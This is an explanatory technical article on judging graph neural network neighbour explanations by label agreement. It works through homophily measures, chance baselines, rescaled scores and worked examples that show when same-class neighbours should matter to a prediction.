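# Judging explanations of node predictions by whether the important neighbours share the node's class

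## Explaining a node's predicted class by its neighbours

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, and a graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. The usual example of a graph is a citation network, where each node is a paper and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper belongs to a class, its research field, and has features, typically a record of which words it contains. In this example, node classification means training on papers whose field is known, then predicting the field of the others.

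Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested their graph convolutional network (GCN) on this task, and later work still uses the GCN as a reference point. One of their datasets, Cora, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven classes. During training the model had the words and links of every paper but the class of only 20 papers per field, 140 in all. It classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a neural network that used the same words but no links reached 55.1%. The GCN gets much of the information it needs from the links, so an explanation of why it put a paper in a particular field should identify which other papers mattered. The paper whose predicted class needs explaining is called the central node.

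### How neighbours affect a prediction

Graph networks combine information from neighbours by message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put into a general form. Every node $v$ has a list of numbers $h_v$, its representation, which starts out as its features. In each layer of the network, node $v$ adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and then updates its own representation:

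$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v).$$

Training sets the parameters of the functions $M$ and $U$. After the last layer, the model turns each node's representation into a probability for each class.

In a one-layer network, the central node receives features only from its direct neighbours. A second layer adds features from nodes two links away, because each neighbour's representation by then includes information from its own neighbours. In general, $k$ layers reach $k$ links. Suppose paper P cites Q, Q cites R and R cites S, with no other links. A one-layer network classifies P with the help of Q. A two-layer network can also use R, but changing the text of S would not affect its prediction for P. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, called the part of the graph within reach the computation graph and pointed out that, together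 with its nodes' features, it fully determines the information behind a prediction. An explanation can therefore ignore everything outside it.

What about the central paper's own words? If a layer does nothing but sum over neighbours, it leaves them out, *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The usual remedy is a self-loop, a link from each node to itself. In matrix terms, let $A$ be the table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link. Kipf and Welling add the identity matrix $I$ to get $\tilde A = A + I$, and their layer is

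$$H^{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H W\right),$$

where the rows of $H$ are the node representations, $W$ holds the trained weights, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, self-loop included. The $\tilde D$ terms scale each contribution by $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of ordinary links of the two nodes. For a central paper with three links, its own features get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with eight links gets 1/6, and a neighbour with no other link gets about 0.35. So an obscure neighbour counts for about twice as much as the popular one before training has had any say in the matter.

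Self-loops also change which neighbours can influence a prediction. In a two-layer network that sums only over neighbours, information must travel exactly two steps. The central node's own features can go to a neighbour and back, but a direct neighbour's features reach the central node only if the two nodes share a neighbour. With self-loops, one of the two steps can stay at the same node, so every direct neighbour's features can reach the central node.

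Some models handle the central node differently. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) compares a self-loop model, $(A+I)XW$, with one that places a node's own features next to the sum of its neighbours' features, $(X \,\|\, AX)W$, where $X$ is the table of features. The self-loop model applies the same weights to a word whether it occurs in the central paper or in a neighbour. The other model learns separate weights, so a word can count towards a class when it occurs in the central paper and against that class when it occurs in a neighbour.

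### What a neighbour explanation looks like

An explainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions and produces a neighbour explanation, which is either a score for how much each nearby node mattered to the prediction or a selected subset of those nodes. For a paper with four neighbours, the scores might be 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and stress that a neighbour's importance is specific to the model. Another network trained on the same papers may rely on different neighbours.

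Many explainers score links instead of nodes, so researchers have to convert link scores into node scores, and there is no agreed way to do it. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, give each node the average score of its links, while Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, split each link's score equally between its two ends. Summing those shares for each node would favour nodes with many links, which averaging would prevent. The same link scores can therefore produce different rankings of neighbours.

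Gradient scores are the simplest kind. The explainer computes how fast the score of the predicted class would change if each feature of a neighbour changed slightly. In the version that Llorente and colleagues use, the saliency map, the importance of neighbour $i$ for central node $k$ is

$$M_k(i) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \left|\frac{\partial y_{kc}}{\partial X_{ij}}\right|,$$

where $y_{kc}$ is the model's score for the predicted class $c$, $X_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of the neighbour and $F$ is the number of features. Because of the absolute value, a neighbour whose words push the model away from class $c$ can score as high as one whose words push towards it.

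GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a mask. It places an adjustable number between 0 and 1 on each link of the computation graph, weakens the links accordingly, and runs the trained model on the result. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P\!\left(Y = y \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X_c\right),$$

that is, to keep the probability of class $y$ high. Here $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the links and features of the computation graph, $\sigma(M)$ is the mask, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A penalty on the size of the mask discourages keeping everything, and a threshold at the end removes the weak links. The links that survive are the explanation.

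Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are nodes or links and the winnings are the model's output. A player's value is the average difference it makes when it joins a coalition, meaning any subset of the other players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

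with $N$ the set of all $n$ players and $f(S)$ the output when only the players in $S$ are present. Take two neighbours. With neither present the model gives the class a probability of 0.2; with A alone 0.6, with B alone 0.3, with both 0.8. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. B's is 0.15, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.6. Unlike the saliency map, Shapley values keep their sign, and as *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) explains, a negative value marks a player that lowers the predicted probability.

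Thirty players already form more than a billion coalitions, so *GNNShap* (2024) and similar methods estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. Computing these values also requires deciding what it means for a node to be absent. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the node's features with the average over the whole graph, which is reasonable but not the only option.

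A graph attention network computes a positive weight for each neighbour, and for the node itself, as part of making its prediction. The weights add up to one and can be used as importance scores without a separate explainer. Ying and colleagues object that a link has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, although the link may be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. An attention weight also doesn't show whether a neighbour counted for or against the predicted class.

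### Faithfulness and plausibility

These methods can disagree about the same prediction, so someone has to decide which ranking to believe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to graphs. Suppose a GCN assigns a paper to the field of neural networks, and the explainer ranks three famous neural-network papers at the top. Most readers would find that convincing, but if the model relied on the word "backpropagation" in the paper it was classifying, the explanation is plausible and unfaithful.

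Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They give the same warning about answers that people supply in advance, because these reflect what the model ought to do.

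Real graphs seldom come with correct explanations, so faithfulness usually can't be measured by comparing each explanation with the correct one. Cora contains the field of every paper, but it cannot list the neighbours that a network trained years later would use. Nor can anyone simply read such a list off the trained network, because although every number in it can be inspected, the prediction depends on all of them together. Rathee and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of true explanations, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still calls the absence of ground truth the deepest difficulty in explaining graph networks.

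One response is to build an artificial graph in which the experimenter plants a part that determines the class, and to treat that part as the correct explanation. Rathee and colleagues caution that the model may predict the class in some other way. Llorente and colleagues (2023) object more strongly that a planted explanation assumes knowledge of what the network has learned, although explainers exist because nobody has that knowledge. Another response is to remove the neighbours that an explainer ranks highest and record how the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats all such tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions, and adds that their results can vary between tasks and models.

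### Explaining the model or explaining the data

What the explanation is meant to explain also matters. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying et al., 2022) distinguishes two purposes. Some users want to understand how the model behaves, so they need an explanation of the predicted class. Others want to understand the phenomenon in the data, in this case why a paper really belongs to its field. They need an explanation of the true class and use the model only as a tool for finding it.

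Explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon differ in which class the explainer has to reproduce. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a paper on genetic algorithms as a neural-network paper. To explain the model, GNNExplainer would search for the links that keep the probability of "neural networks" high. To explain the phenomenon, it would use the same trained model but search for the links that favour "genetic algorithms", and it might return different neighbours. When the model is right, the two classes are the same. PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a widely used software library for graph networks, has a setting for this choice with the values "model" and "phenomenon", as PyG's *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes. Faithfulness is a standard for judging explanations of the model.

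### Homophily and the label-agreement check

Papers mostly cite papers in their own field. The general name for this tendency of like to link with like is homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. A graph is homophilous if its links mostly join nodes of the same class and heterophilous if they mostly join nodes of different classes. For a single node $v$ with class $y_v$, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, define local homophily, following Loveland and colleagues, as

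$$h_v = \frac{|\{u \in N(v) : y_u = y_v\}|}{|N(v)|},$$

the share of all its direct neighbours that have its class. A paper with ten neighbours, seven of them in its own field, has a local homophily of 0.7. Importance plays no part in this figure: a neighbour that the model ignored counts as much as one that decided the prediction.

Ness and colleagues call a dataset homophilic when the average of $h_v$ is above 0.5. But Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, warn that raw homophily figures depend on the number and balance of the classes. With seven equally common classes and links placed at random, about one link in seven would join two nodes of the same class. An average of 0.3 in a graph with those seven classes is well below the 0.5 threshold but about twice what chance would produce.

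Homophily depends on the classes as well as the links. Two of the datasets in Ness and colleagues' study are the same citation graph with different classes. The graph is homophilic when the classes are subject areas and heterophilic when they are years of publication. Loveland and colleagues report that local homophily also varies widely between nodes in many real graphs, so a graph's average may not describe a particular node. For example, a paper that applies statistics to biology may have neighbours mostly in other fields even though the network around it is strongly homophilic.

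Homophily has long been useful for classification. Label propagation, an older method that *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a simple yet effective baseline, uses no neural network. It spreads known classes along the links, so that papers without a class take one from their neighbours, and it works well when homophily is strong. Kipf and Welling did not want to build homophily into their model, because links may carry information other than similarity. A GCN can learn to use neighbours of the same class, but its design does not require this.

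The label-agreement check takes the neighbours that an explainer ranks highest, computes the share that have the same class as the central node, and compares it with the share that a random ranking would give. An invented example from Ying and colleagues illustrates the intuition. A network predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation picks out a circle of friends who enjoy ball games. Similarly, if a model recognises a neural-network paper by the neural-network papers around it, a good explainer should rank those papers above papers on other topics. The check takes little extra work because the classes are already in the dataset and nobody has to plant an explanation or run the model again.

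## Computing label agreement and the score chance would give

For a central node $v$ with class $y_v$, let $T_k(v)$ be the $k$ neighbours that an explainer ranks highest. Label agreement is the share of them that have the central node's class:

$$A_k(v) = \frac{|\{u \in T_k(v) : y_u = y_v\}|}{k}.$$

This is the formula for local homophily, applied to only the top-ranked neighbours instead of all neighbours. It assumes each node has one class, so nodes with several labels need some measure of label overlap instead.

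In the earlier example, the paper's four neighbours score 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. If the first and third are in its field, agreement is 1 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$, 0.67 for $k=3$ and 0.5 for $k=4$, where it equals local homophily. The order within the top $k$ does not affect agreement, although practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) said that two explanations disagree if they have the same top features in a different order.

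A weighted version uses the scores themselves and does without $k$:

$$A_w(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} s_u\,[y_u = y_v]}{\sum_{u \in N(v)} s_u},$$

where $s_u \ge 0$ is the score of neighbour $u$ and the bracket is 1 if the classes match and 0 otherwise. The paper above gets $(0.9+0.1)/1.45 = 0.69$. The drawback is that the result depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring all four would leave the ranking alone but raise weighted agreement to 0.83. This matters in practice, because Llorente and colleagues read off GNNExplainer's mask values before the step that squeezes them between 0 and 1, to stop high values from bunching together. The ranking is the same before and after that step, but the weights are not, and the earlier values can be negative.

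### What a random ranking scores

In a random ranking, every neighbour is equally likely to be first, so the probability that the first neighbour shares the node's class is $h_v$, the local homophily. The same is true of every other place in the top $k$, so the average agreement over all random rankings is $h_v$ for any $k$. The weighted version has the same average when the scores are shuffled among the neighbours.

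Published homophily figures therefore also give the agreement expected by chance. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl and colleagues, 2026) lists average local homophily for 15 datasets, including 0.92 for Physics (a co-author network), 0.83 for Cora, 0.38 for Amazon-Ratings (products that people buy together) and 0.05 for Roman-Empire (words in a Wikipedia article). An explainer with an agreement of 0.85 on Cora is barely better than shuffling, while one with 0.25 on Roman-Empire has found same-class neighbours five times as often as chance would.

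Networks with similar averages can also differ in how local homophily varies across their nodes. Wisconsin, a small network of web pages, and Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia articles, have averages of 0.17 and 0.19, but Jami and colleagues show that most Wisconsin nodes have very low local homophily while Squirrel's are more spread out. The comparison with chance therefore has to use the same central nodes as the explainer's score, and should preferably be made node by node.

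How far can a single random ranking stray from the average? Suppose a central node has ten neighbours, eight of them in its class, and $k=5$. The expected agreement is 0.8. The number $j$ of same-class neighbours in the top five follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{8}{j}\binom{2}{5-j}}{\binom{10}{5}}.$$

Of the 252 possible top fives, 56 contain five same-class neighbours, 140 contain four and 56 contain three. A random ranking therefore has a 78% chance (196 of 252) of reaching an agreement of at least 0.8. An agreement of 0.8 for this node is no evidence in the explainer's favour, and even a perfect 1.0 has a 22% chance of occurring at random.

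Averaging over many nodes reduces the variation due to chance. If the rankings are independent, the standard deviation of a random ranking's score falls from 0.13 for one such node to 0.013 for the average of 100. An average of 0.84 would then be three standard deviations above chance.

Suppose only two of the ten neighbours share the central node's class. Choosing five neighbours at random would then score 0.2 on average, and the highest possible score is 0.4, because at most two of the five chosen can share the class. If the model relied on exactly those two neighbours, even a perfect explainer could not score above 0.4.

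| Agreement for $k=5$ | 8 of 10 neighbours share the class | 2 of 10 share the class |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible ranking | 0.6 | 0 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best possible ranking | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The worst possible ranking for the first node scores higher than the best possible ranking for the second, so raw agreement is a poor way to compare explainers across nodes or datasets.

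### Lift and the rescaled score

The simplest correction is to subtract the chance level. Call the result lift:

$$L_k(v) = A_k(v) - h_v.$$

In both ten-neighbour examples, lift ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. One could instead divide agreement by the chance level, but the best possible ratio would then be 1.25 for the first node and 2 for the second, and the ratio would be undefined for a node without same-class neighbours.

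Lift still depends on how much room there is above chance. With $m_v$ same-class neighbours, the ceiling is $c_k(v) = \min(1, m_v/k)$, and a rescaled score expresses lift as a share of the available room:

$$R_k(v) = \frac{A_k(v) - h_v}{c_k(v) - h_v}.$$

The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 at the ceiling. Four same-class neighbours out of five gives 0 for the first node, and two out of five gives 1 for the second. The score has no fixed minimum. If $k$ is 3 instead of 5, the worst ranking for the first node still contains one same-class neighbour, and its rescaled score is −2.3. A few such nodes can sharply lower an average, which is a reason to average the lift and the room above chance separately, then divide the first average by the second.

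Neither score is defined for a node with fewer than $k$ neighbours, because it has no top $k$. With exactly $k$ neighbours, every ranking selects all of them, so lift is zero and the rescaled score is zero divided by zero. The same happens when all or none of the neighbours share the central node's class. An evaluation must leave these nodes out of the rescaled average, and they may be a large part of the data in a strongly homophilous graph. The number of excluded nodes should be reported with the result, because the average covers only nodes with mixed neighbourhoods.

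### Choices that change the score

Suppose, as before, that a model classifies a paper on genetic algorithms as a neural-network paper. Four of its five top-ranked neighbours are neural-network papers, the fifth is on genetic algorithms, and the model classifies all five correctly. True agreement, which uses the dataset's labels, is 0.2. Predicted agreement, which uses the labels the model assigns, is 0.8. Predicted agreement makes more sense for judging an explanation of the model, because the model had some basis for its mistake too. For this reason, Llorente and colleagues keep wrongly classified nodes in their tests.

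The chance level can differ between predicted and true labels, because a GCN mixes the features of linked nodes, which may make their predictions more alike than their true classes. Agreement and chance must therefore be computed from the same set of labels.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, use predicted labels to study when a network's confidence is reliable. They count the agreeing neighbours $n_a$ and the disagreeing neighbours $n_d$ and compute $\log\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}$. Adding 1 to each count keeps the result finite when a count is zero. It also gives a node with one neighbour, which agrees, a lower score (0.69) than a node with ten neighbours that all agree (2.40), though the share of agreeing neighbours is 1 for both. The same formula would work for the top-ranked neighbours.

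The choice of $k$ depends on how many neighbours the nodes have. Cora has about four per paper, so $k=5$ would exclude many of its papers. The average ranges from 2.9 in Roman-Empire to 88 in Tolokers, a network of crowdworkers, among the datasets in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023). Five neighbours are therefore a small selection in Tolokers but more than a typical word has in Roman-Empire. One could shrink $k$ for nodes with few neighbours, but this moves their scores closer to local homophily. One could also take a fixed percentage of neighbours, as Llorente and colleagues do when they delete neighbours in steps of 10%. They also ignore neighbours with zero importance. If such neighbours are needed to fill the top $k$, the evaluation should break the ties at random, because their order is arbitrary.

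A two-layer network also uses nodes two links away, and an explainer may rank them together with the direct neighbours. The chance level is then the same-class share of the whole pool, which can be very different from local homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) analyses a simplified graph in which a share $h$ of each node's neighbours have its class, the others are spread evenly over the remaining $C-1$ classes, and a neighbour's class depends only on the node's own. A node two links away then has the central node's class with probability

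$$h^2 + \frac{(1-h)^2}{C-1},$$

either because both steps stay within the class or because the first step leaves it and the second returns. With two classes and $h=0.1$ this is 0.82, so direct neighbours nearly always differ from the central node while their neighbours mostly match it. With seven classes and $h=0.8$ it is 0.65. In that second graph an explainer could beat the pooled chance level just by ranking direct neighbours first, in any order. Shuffling the scores separately at each distance removes this advantage.

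The central node is better left out when judging neighbour explanations. It always agrees with itself, and it may well be the most important node in a network with self-loops. In the earlier example of a node with two same-class neighbours out of ten, if the central node takes first place and random neighbours fill the other four, average agreement is $(1 + 4 \times 0.2)/5 = 0.36$ instead of 0.2. Llorente and colleagues leave the central node out because they want to measure the influence of its neighbours. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (Kim and Oh, 2022) uses a divergence measure to compare attention weights with label agreement, and includes the central node because the attention weights cover it.

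Signed and absolute scores can also rank neighbours differently. For example, a same-class neighbour might score +0.5, while two neighbours from other classes score −0.6 and +0.1. Agreement for $k=1$ is 1 if neighbours are ranked by signed score, because the same-class neighbour comes first, but 0 if they are ranked by absolute score, because the neighbour with −0.6 does. That neighbour may well have had the largest effect, and it is unsurprising that a node from another class pushed the model away from the predicted class. Llorente and colleagues note that an earlier adaptation of saliency maps to graphs kept only the positive gradients. Signed scores suit label agreement better because the check is meant to assess neighbours that support the predicted class.

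Some neighbours have no label. The Elliptic dataset, which *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019) introduced, is a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions linked by payments. According to *GuiltyWalker* (2021), 21% of them are labelled "licit", 2% "illicit" and 77% "unknown". If only one of the top five neighbours has a label and it agrees with the node's, agreement is 1.0 when the evaluation drops the other four and 0.2 when it counts them as disagreeing. A safer procedure is to drop unlabelled neighbours before ranking and compute chance from those that remain, although this tests only part of the explanation. Treating "unknown" as a third class would be a mistake because two randomly chosen transactions would then match 64% of the time, almost always with both unknown.

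### Correcting for unequal classes

Local homophily is the right chance level for a particular node whatever the class sizes, because it counts the neighbours that are actually there. But a high average says little about whether links favour nodes of the same class. Clarkson (2023), in *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification*, derives what to expect if the classes had nothing to do with the links. If each node independently gets class $c$ with probability $p_c$, two linked nodes both get class $c$ with probability $p_c^2$, so expected homophily is

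$$\sum_{c} p_c^2.$$

Two classes of equal size give a chance score of 0.5. In *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) point out that a 98:2 split gives 0.96 even when nodes have no tendency to link to others of their own class.

Clarkson calls a graph homophilous if its average local homophily exceeds this expected value. Reddit2, a graph of Reddit posts with 41 classes, has an average of 0.812 against an expected 0.051. Flickr, a graph of images with seven classes, has an average of 0.319 against an expected 0.266, so it counts as weakly homophilous by this standard but heterophilous by the common threshold of 0.5.

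Class shares are not quite enough when some classes have more links per node than others. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, therefore replace $p_c$ with $\bar p_c$, the share of all link ends that belong to nodes of class $c$. This corresponds to cutting every link in half and joining the ends at random. They start from edge homophily $h_{\text{edge}}$, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class, and define adjusted homophily as

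$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_c \bar p_c^2}{1 - \sum_c \bar p_c^2}.$$

Like the rescaled score above, this is the observed value minus chance, divided by the maximum minus chance. The same expression gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, if we treat the classes at the two ends of each link as the two ratings.

The difference between $p_c$ and $\bar p_c$ matters in the Questions dataset, which links users of a question-answering website who answered one another. The task is to predict which users remained active, and 97% did. Based on class shares alone, expected homophily would be 0.94, so the observed edge homophily of 0.84 looks heterophilous. But adjusted homophily is 0.02, slightly above chance. These figures imply that the other 3% of users account for about 9% of link ends, which lowers the expected value to about 0.84.

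Mironov and Prokhorenkova object that adjusted homophily has no fixed minimum. Three nodes of three different classes, all linked to one another, score −0.50, and four nodes of four classes score −0.33, though neither graph has a single same-class link. Their alternative, unbiased homophily, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when links ignore class. For two classes it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{c_{11}c_{22}} - c_{12}}{\sqrt{c_{11}c_{22}} + c_{12}},$$

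where $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ are the shares of links within each class and $c_{12}$ is half the share of links between them. Adjusted homophily remains in use all the same. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) reports it next to edge homophily, as a description of the graph and not as a measure of how informative the neighbours are.

Minesweeper, a benchmark based on the computer game, shows how misleading the uncorrected figure can be. Platonov and colleagues (2023) describe a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each linked to the eight cells around it, with mines in a randomly chosen 20% of cells. The model has to predict which cells are mines. Edge homophily is 0.68, so *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) lists Minesweeper among the homophilic graphs. But chance alone would give the same score, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Adjusted homophily is 0.01, and unbiased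 homophily is 0 for the expected link shares, $c_{11}=0.64$, $c_{22}=0.04$ and $c_{12}=0.16$.

A random ranking of neighbours on Minesweeper therefore has an average agreement of about 0.8 for safe cells and 0.2 for mines, which gives 0.68 overall. For cells away from the edge of the grid and $k=5$, a ranking that always put same-class neighbours first would average 0.99 for safe cells but only 0.32 for mines. An explainer tested mostly on safe cells would score far higher than one tested mostly on mines, even if both ranked neighbours at random.

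The neighbours are nonetheless very useful for the task. Platonov and colleagues measured how often a model rates a random mine as more likely to be a mine than a random safe cell. Guessing would give 50%. A network that ignored the links scored 51%, and their GCN scored 90%. The features of half the cells give the number of mines around them, and the number is hidden for the other half. A neighbour's number can help to locate a mine whether or not the neighbour is a mine itself.

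## When same-class neighbours should matter to a prediction, and when they should not

In Cora, a paper's words correlate with its class, unlike the numbers in Minesweeper, so papers from the same field are natural evidence for predicting that class. Solving a small network by hand shows which conditions make same-class neighbours the important ones.

### Contributions in a linear network

Take a single layer that averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours and has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class:

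$$z_c(v) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \in N(v)} w_c \cdot x_u .$$

Neighbour $u$ contributes $w_c \cdot x_u / d$ to the score for class $c$, and these contributions add up exactly to the score, so we know the correct explanation. Shapley values equal these contributions if removing a neighbour means setting its features to zero. A saliency map can't distinguish the neighbours, because the gradient is $w_c/d$ for all of them.

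This formula does not include the neighbour's class, which can matter only through the features. Suppose that a neighbour of class $b$ has the average features $\mu_b$ of its class, plus noise. On average, it then contributes $K_{bc}/d$ to class $c$, where $K_{bc} = w_c \cdot \mu_b$. For a class-A node, same-class neighbours contribute most to class A if $K_{AA}$ is larger than $K_{bA}$ for every other class $b$.

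Training determines $K$. Let $H_{ab}$ be the share of class-$b$ nodes among the neighbours of a typical class-$a$ node, a table that Zhu, Yan and colleagues, in *Heterophily and Graph Neural Networks*, call the class compatibility matrix. If every training node has the typical mix for its class, and training achieves a score of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, then

$$\sum_b H_{ab}K_{bc} = \begin{cases}1 & a=c\\ 0 & a \ne c\end{cases} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad K = H^{-1}.$$

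This requires that $H$ has an inverse and that no class's average features are a combination of the others'.

With two classes and a homophily of $h$ in both, a same-class neighbour contributes $\frac{h}{d(2h-1)}$ and a neighbour of the other class $-\frac{1-h}{d(2h-1)}$. For ten neighbours the numbers are:

| Homophily | Each same-class neighbour | Each other-class neighbour | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
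| 0.9 | +0.1125 | −0.0125 | 9 × 0.1125 − 0.0125 = 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.0125 | +0.1125 | 9 × 0.1125 − 0.0125 = 1 |

The two networks classify equally well, but the exact explanation's label agreement for its top five neighbours is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

The turning point is at 0.5 only because there are two classes. With $C$ classes, if a node's other-class neighbours are spread evenly over the remaining $C-1$, the same algebra gives a turning point of $h = 1/C$, the homophily expected from random links between classes of equal size. In the earlier example of seven classes and a homophily of 0.3, a same-class neighbour contributes $4.8/d$ and any other neighbour $-0.6/d$, so label agreement would work well even though the graph counts as heterophilous.

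Whether same-class neighbours should matter can also differ between classes in the same network. Zhu and colleagues mention an online purchasing network of fraudsters, accomplices and honest users. Suppose that 90% of an honest user's neighbours are honest, 5% are fraudsters and 5% are accomplices. Suppose also that fraudsters and accomplices each have 80% of their neighbours in the other group, 10% in their own group and 10% among honest users. Inverting this table shows that an honest neighbour contributes $1.13/d$ towards "honest". Towards "fraudster", an accomplice contributes $1.28/d$ and another fraudster contributes $-0.15/d$. Exact explanations from this network would have an agreement near 1 for honest users and near 0 for fraudsters.

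Self-loops move the turning point. Loveland and colleagues solved their self-loop model for two classes. If a test node's local homophily exceeds the training value $h$ by $\alpha$, its scores for the right and the wrong class are

$$[\,1 + b_1\alpha,\; -b_1\alpha\,], \qquad b_1 = \frac{d}{1 + d(2h-1)}.$$

The factor $b_1$ becomes negative when $h$ is below $0.5 - 1/(2d)$, which is 0.45 for nodes with ten neighbours and 0.25 for nodes with two. The same weights apply to the node's own features, which always match its class, and to its neighbours' features, so reversing the sign takes more heterophily than it would with the neighbours' features alone.

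Suppose we train this network with $h = 0.1$ and ten neighbours per node, and test it on a node with eight same-class neighbours. Here $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $b_1$ is −1.43, so the scores are 0 for the right class and 1 for the wrong one. The eight same-class neighbours caused the mistake. An exact explanation of the predicted class would rank them first and have a true agreement of 1.

### When the evidence comes from another class

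A single node shows what this does to the check. Suppose a class-A node has ten neighbours, eight of class B, one of class A and one of class C, and there is no self-loop, so its own features play no part. The network has learned weights towards class A of 2 for a B neighbour, 0 for an A neighbour and −1 for a C neighbour. The score for class A is

$$\frac{8 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 + 1 \times (-1)}{10} = 1.5.$$

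Each B neighbour contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.6. The C neighbour subtracts 0.1, and the A neighbour contributes nothing. The top five neighbours in the exact explanation are all in class B, so agreement is zero.

A second explainer ranks the A neighbour first, followed by four B neighbours. Its agreement is 1 for $k=1$ and 0.2 for $k=5$, so it looks better, but its ranking is wrong. Setting the A neighbour's features to zero would leave the score at 1.5, while doing the same to any B neighbour would lower it to 1.3.

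Correcting for chance doesn't fix the check. The chance level for this node is 0.1 and the ceiling for $k=5$ is 0.2, so the rescaled score is 1 for the wrong explainer and −1 for the exact one. A score of −1 on one such node would not mean much, because half of all random rankings also leave the A neighbour out of the top five. But over hundreds of similar nodes, the exact explainer would reliably score worse than random rankings.

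Zhu and colleagues describe some networks designed for heterophily that use signed messages, which ideally multiply the features of a different-class neighbour by −1 and leave those of a same-class neighbour unchanged. In a graph with two classes of opposite features, every neighbour would then make the same positive contribution, so an exact explanation would rank them all equally. Breaking the tie at random would give agreement at the chance level, and an evaluator who saw only the agreement could not tell this explanation from noise.

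### Evidence against a rival class

Different-class neighbours can also come first in homophilous graphs, provided there are at least three classes. A network predicts the class with the highest score, so a neighbour can support class A by lowering the score of its closest rival. Suppose the rival is B and consider two neighbours:

| Neighbour | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score | Effect on the margin of A over B |
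|---|---|---|---|
| Same class (A) | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Third class (C) | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.7 |

Ranking the neighbours by their effect on A's score puts the same-class neighbour first, so agreement for $k=1$ is 1, while ranking them by their effect on the margin puts the class-C neighbour first, so agreement is 0. If A and B were tied at 50% without these two neighbours, and every other class had negligible probability, adding only the class-C neighbour would raise the probability of A to 67%, and adding only the same-class neighbour would raise it to 57%.

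Which ranking is correct depends on what the explanation is supposed to explain, but ranking by the margin is better justified. The softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose another network has slightly different weights, so that the class-C neighbour adds 0.5 more to every class's score than before. It now adds 0.6 to A and takes 0.1 from B. Its effect on the margin is still 0.7, and every probability is the same as before. But the neighbour now also ranks first by its effect on A's score, so label agreement based on that score drops from 1 to 0 even though the two networks make identical predictions.

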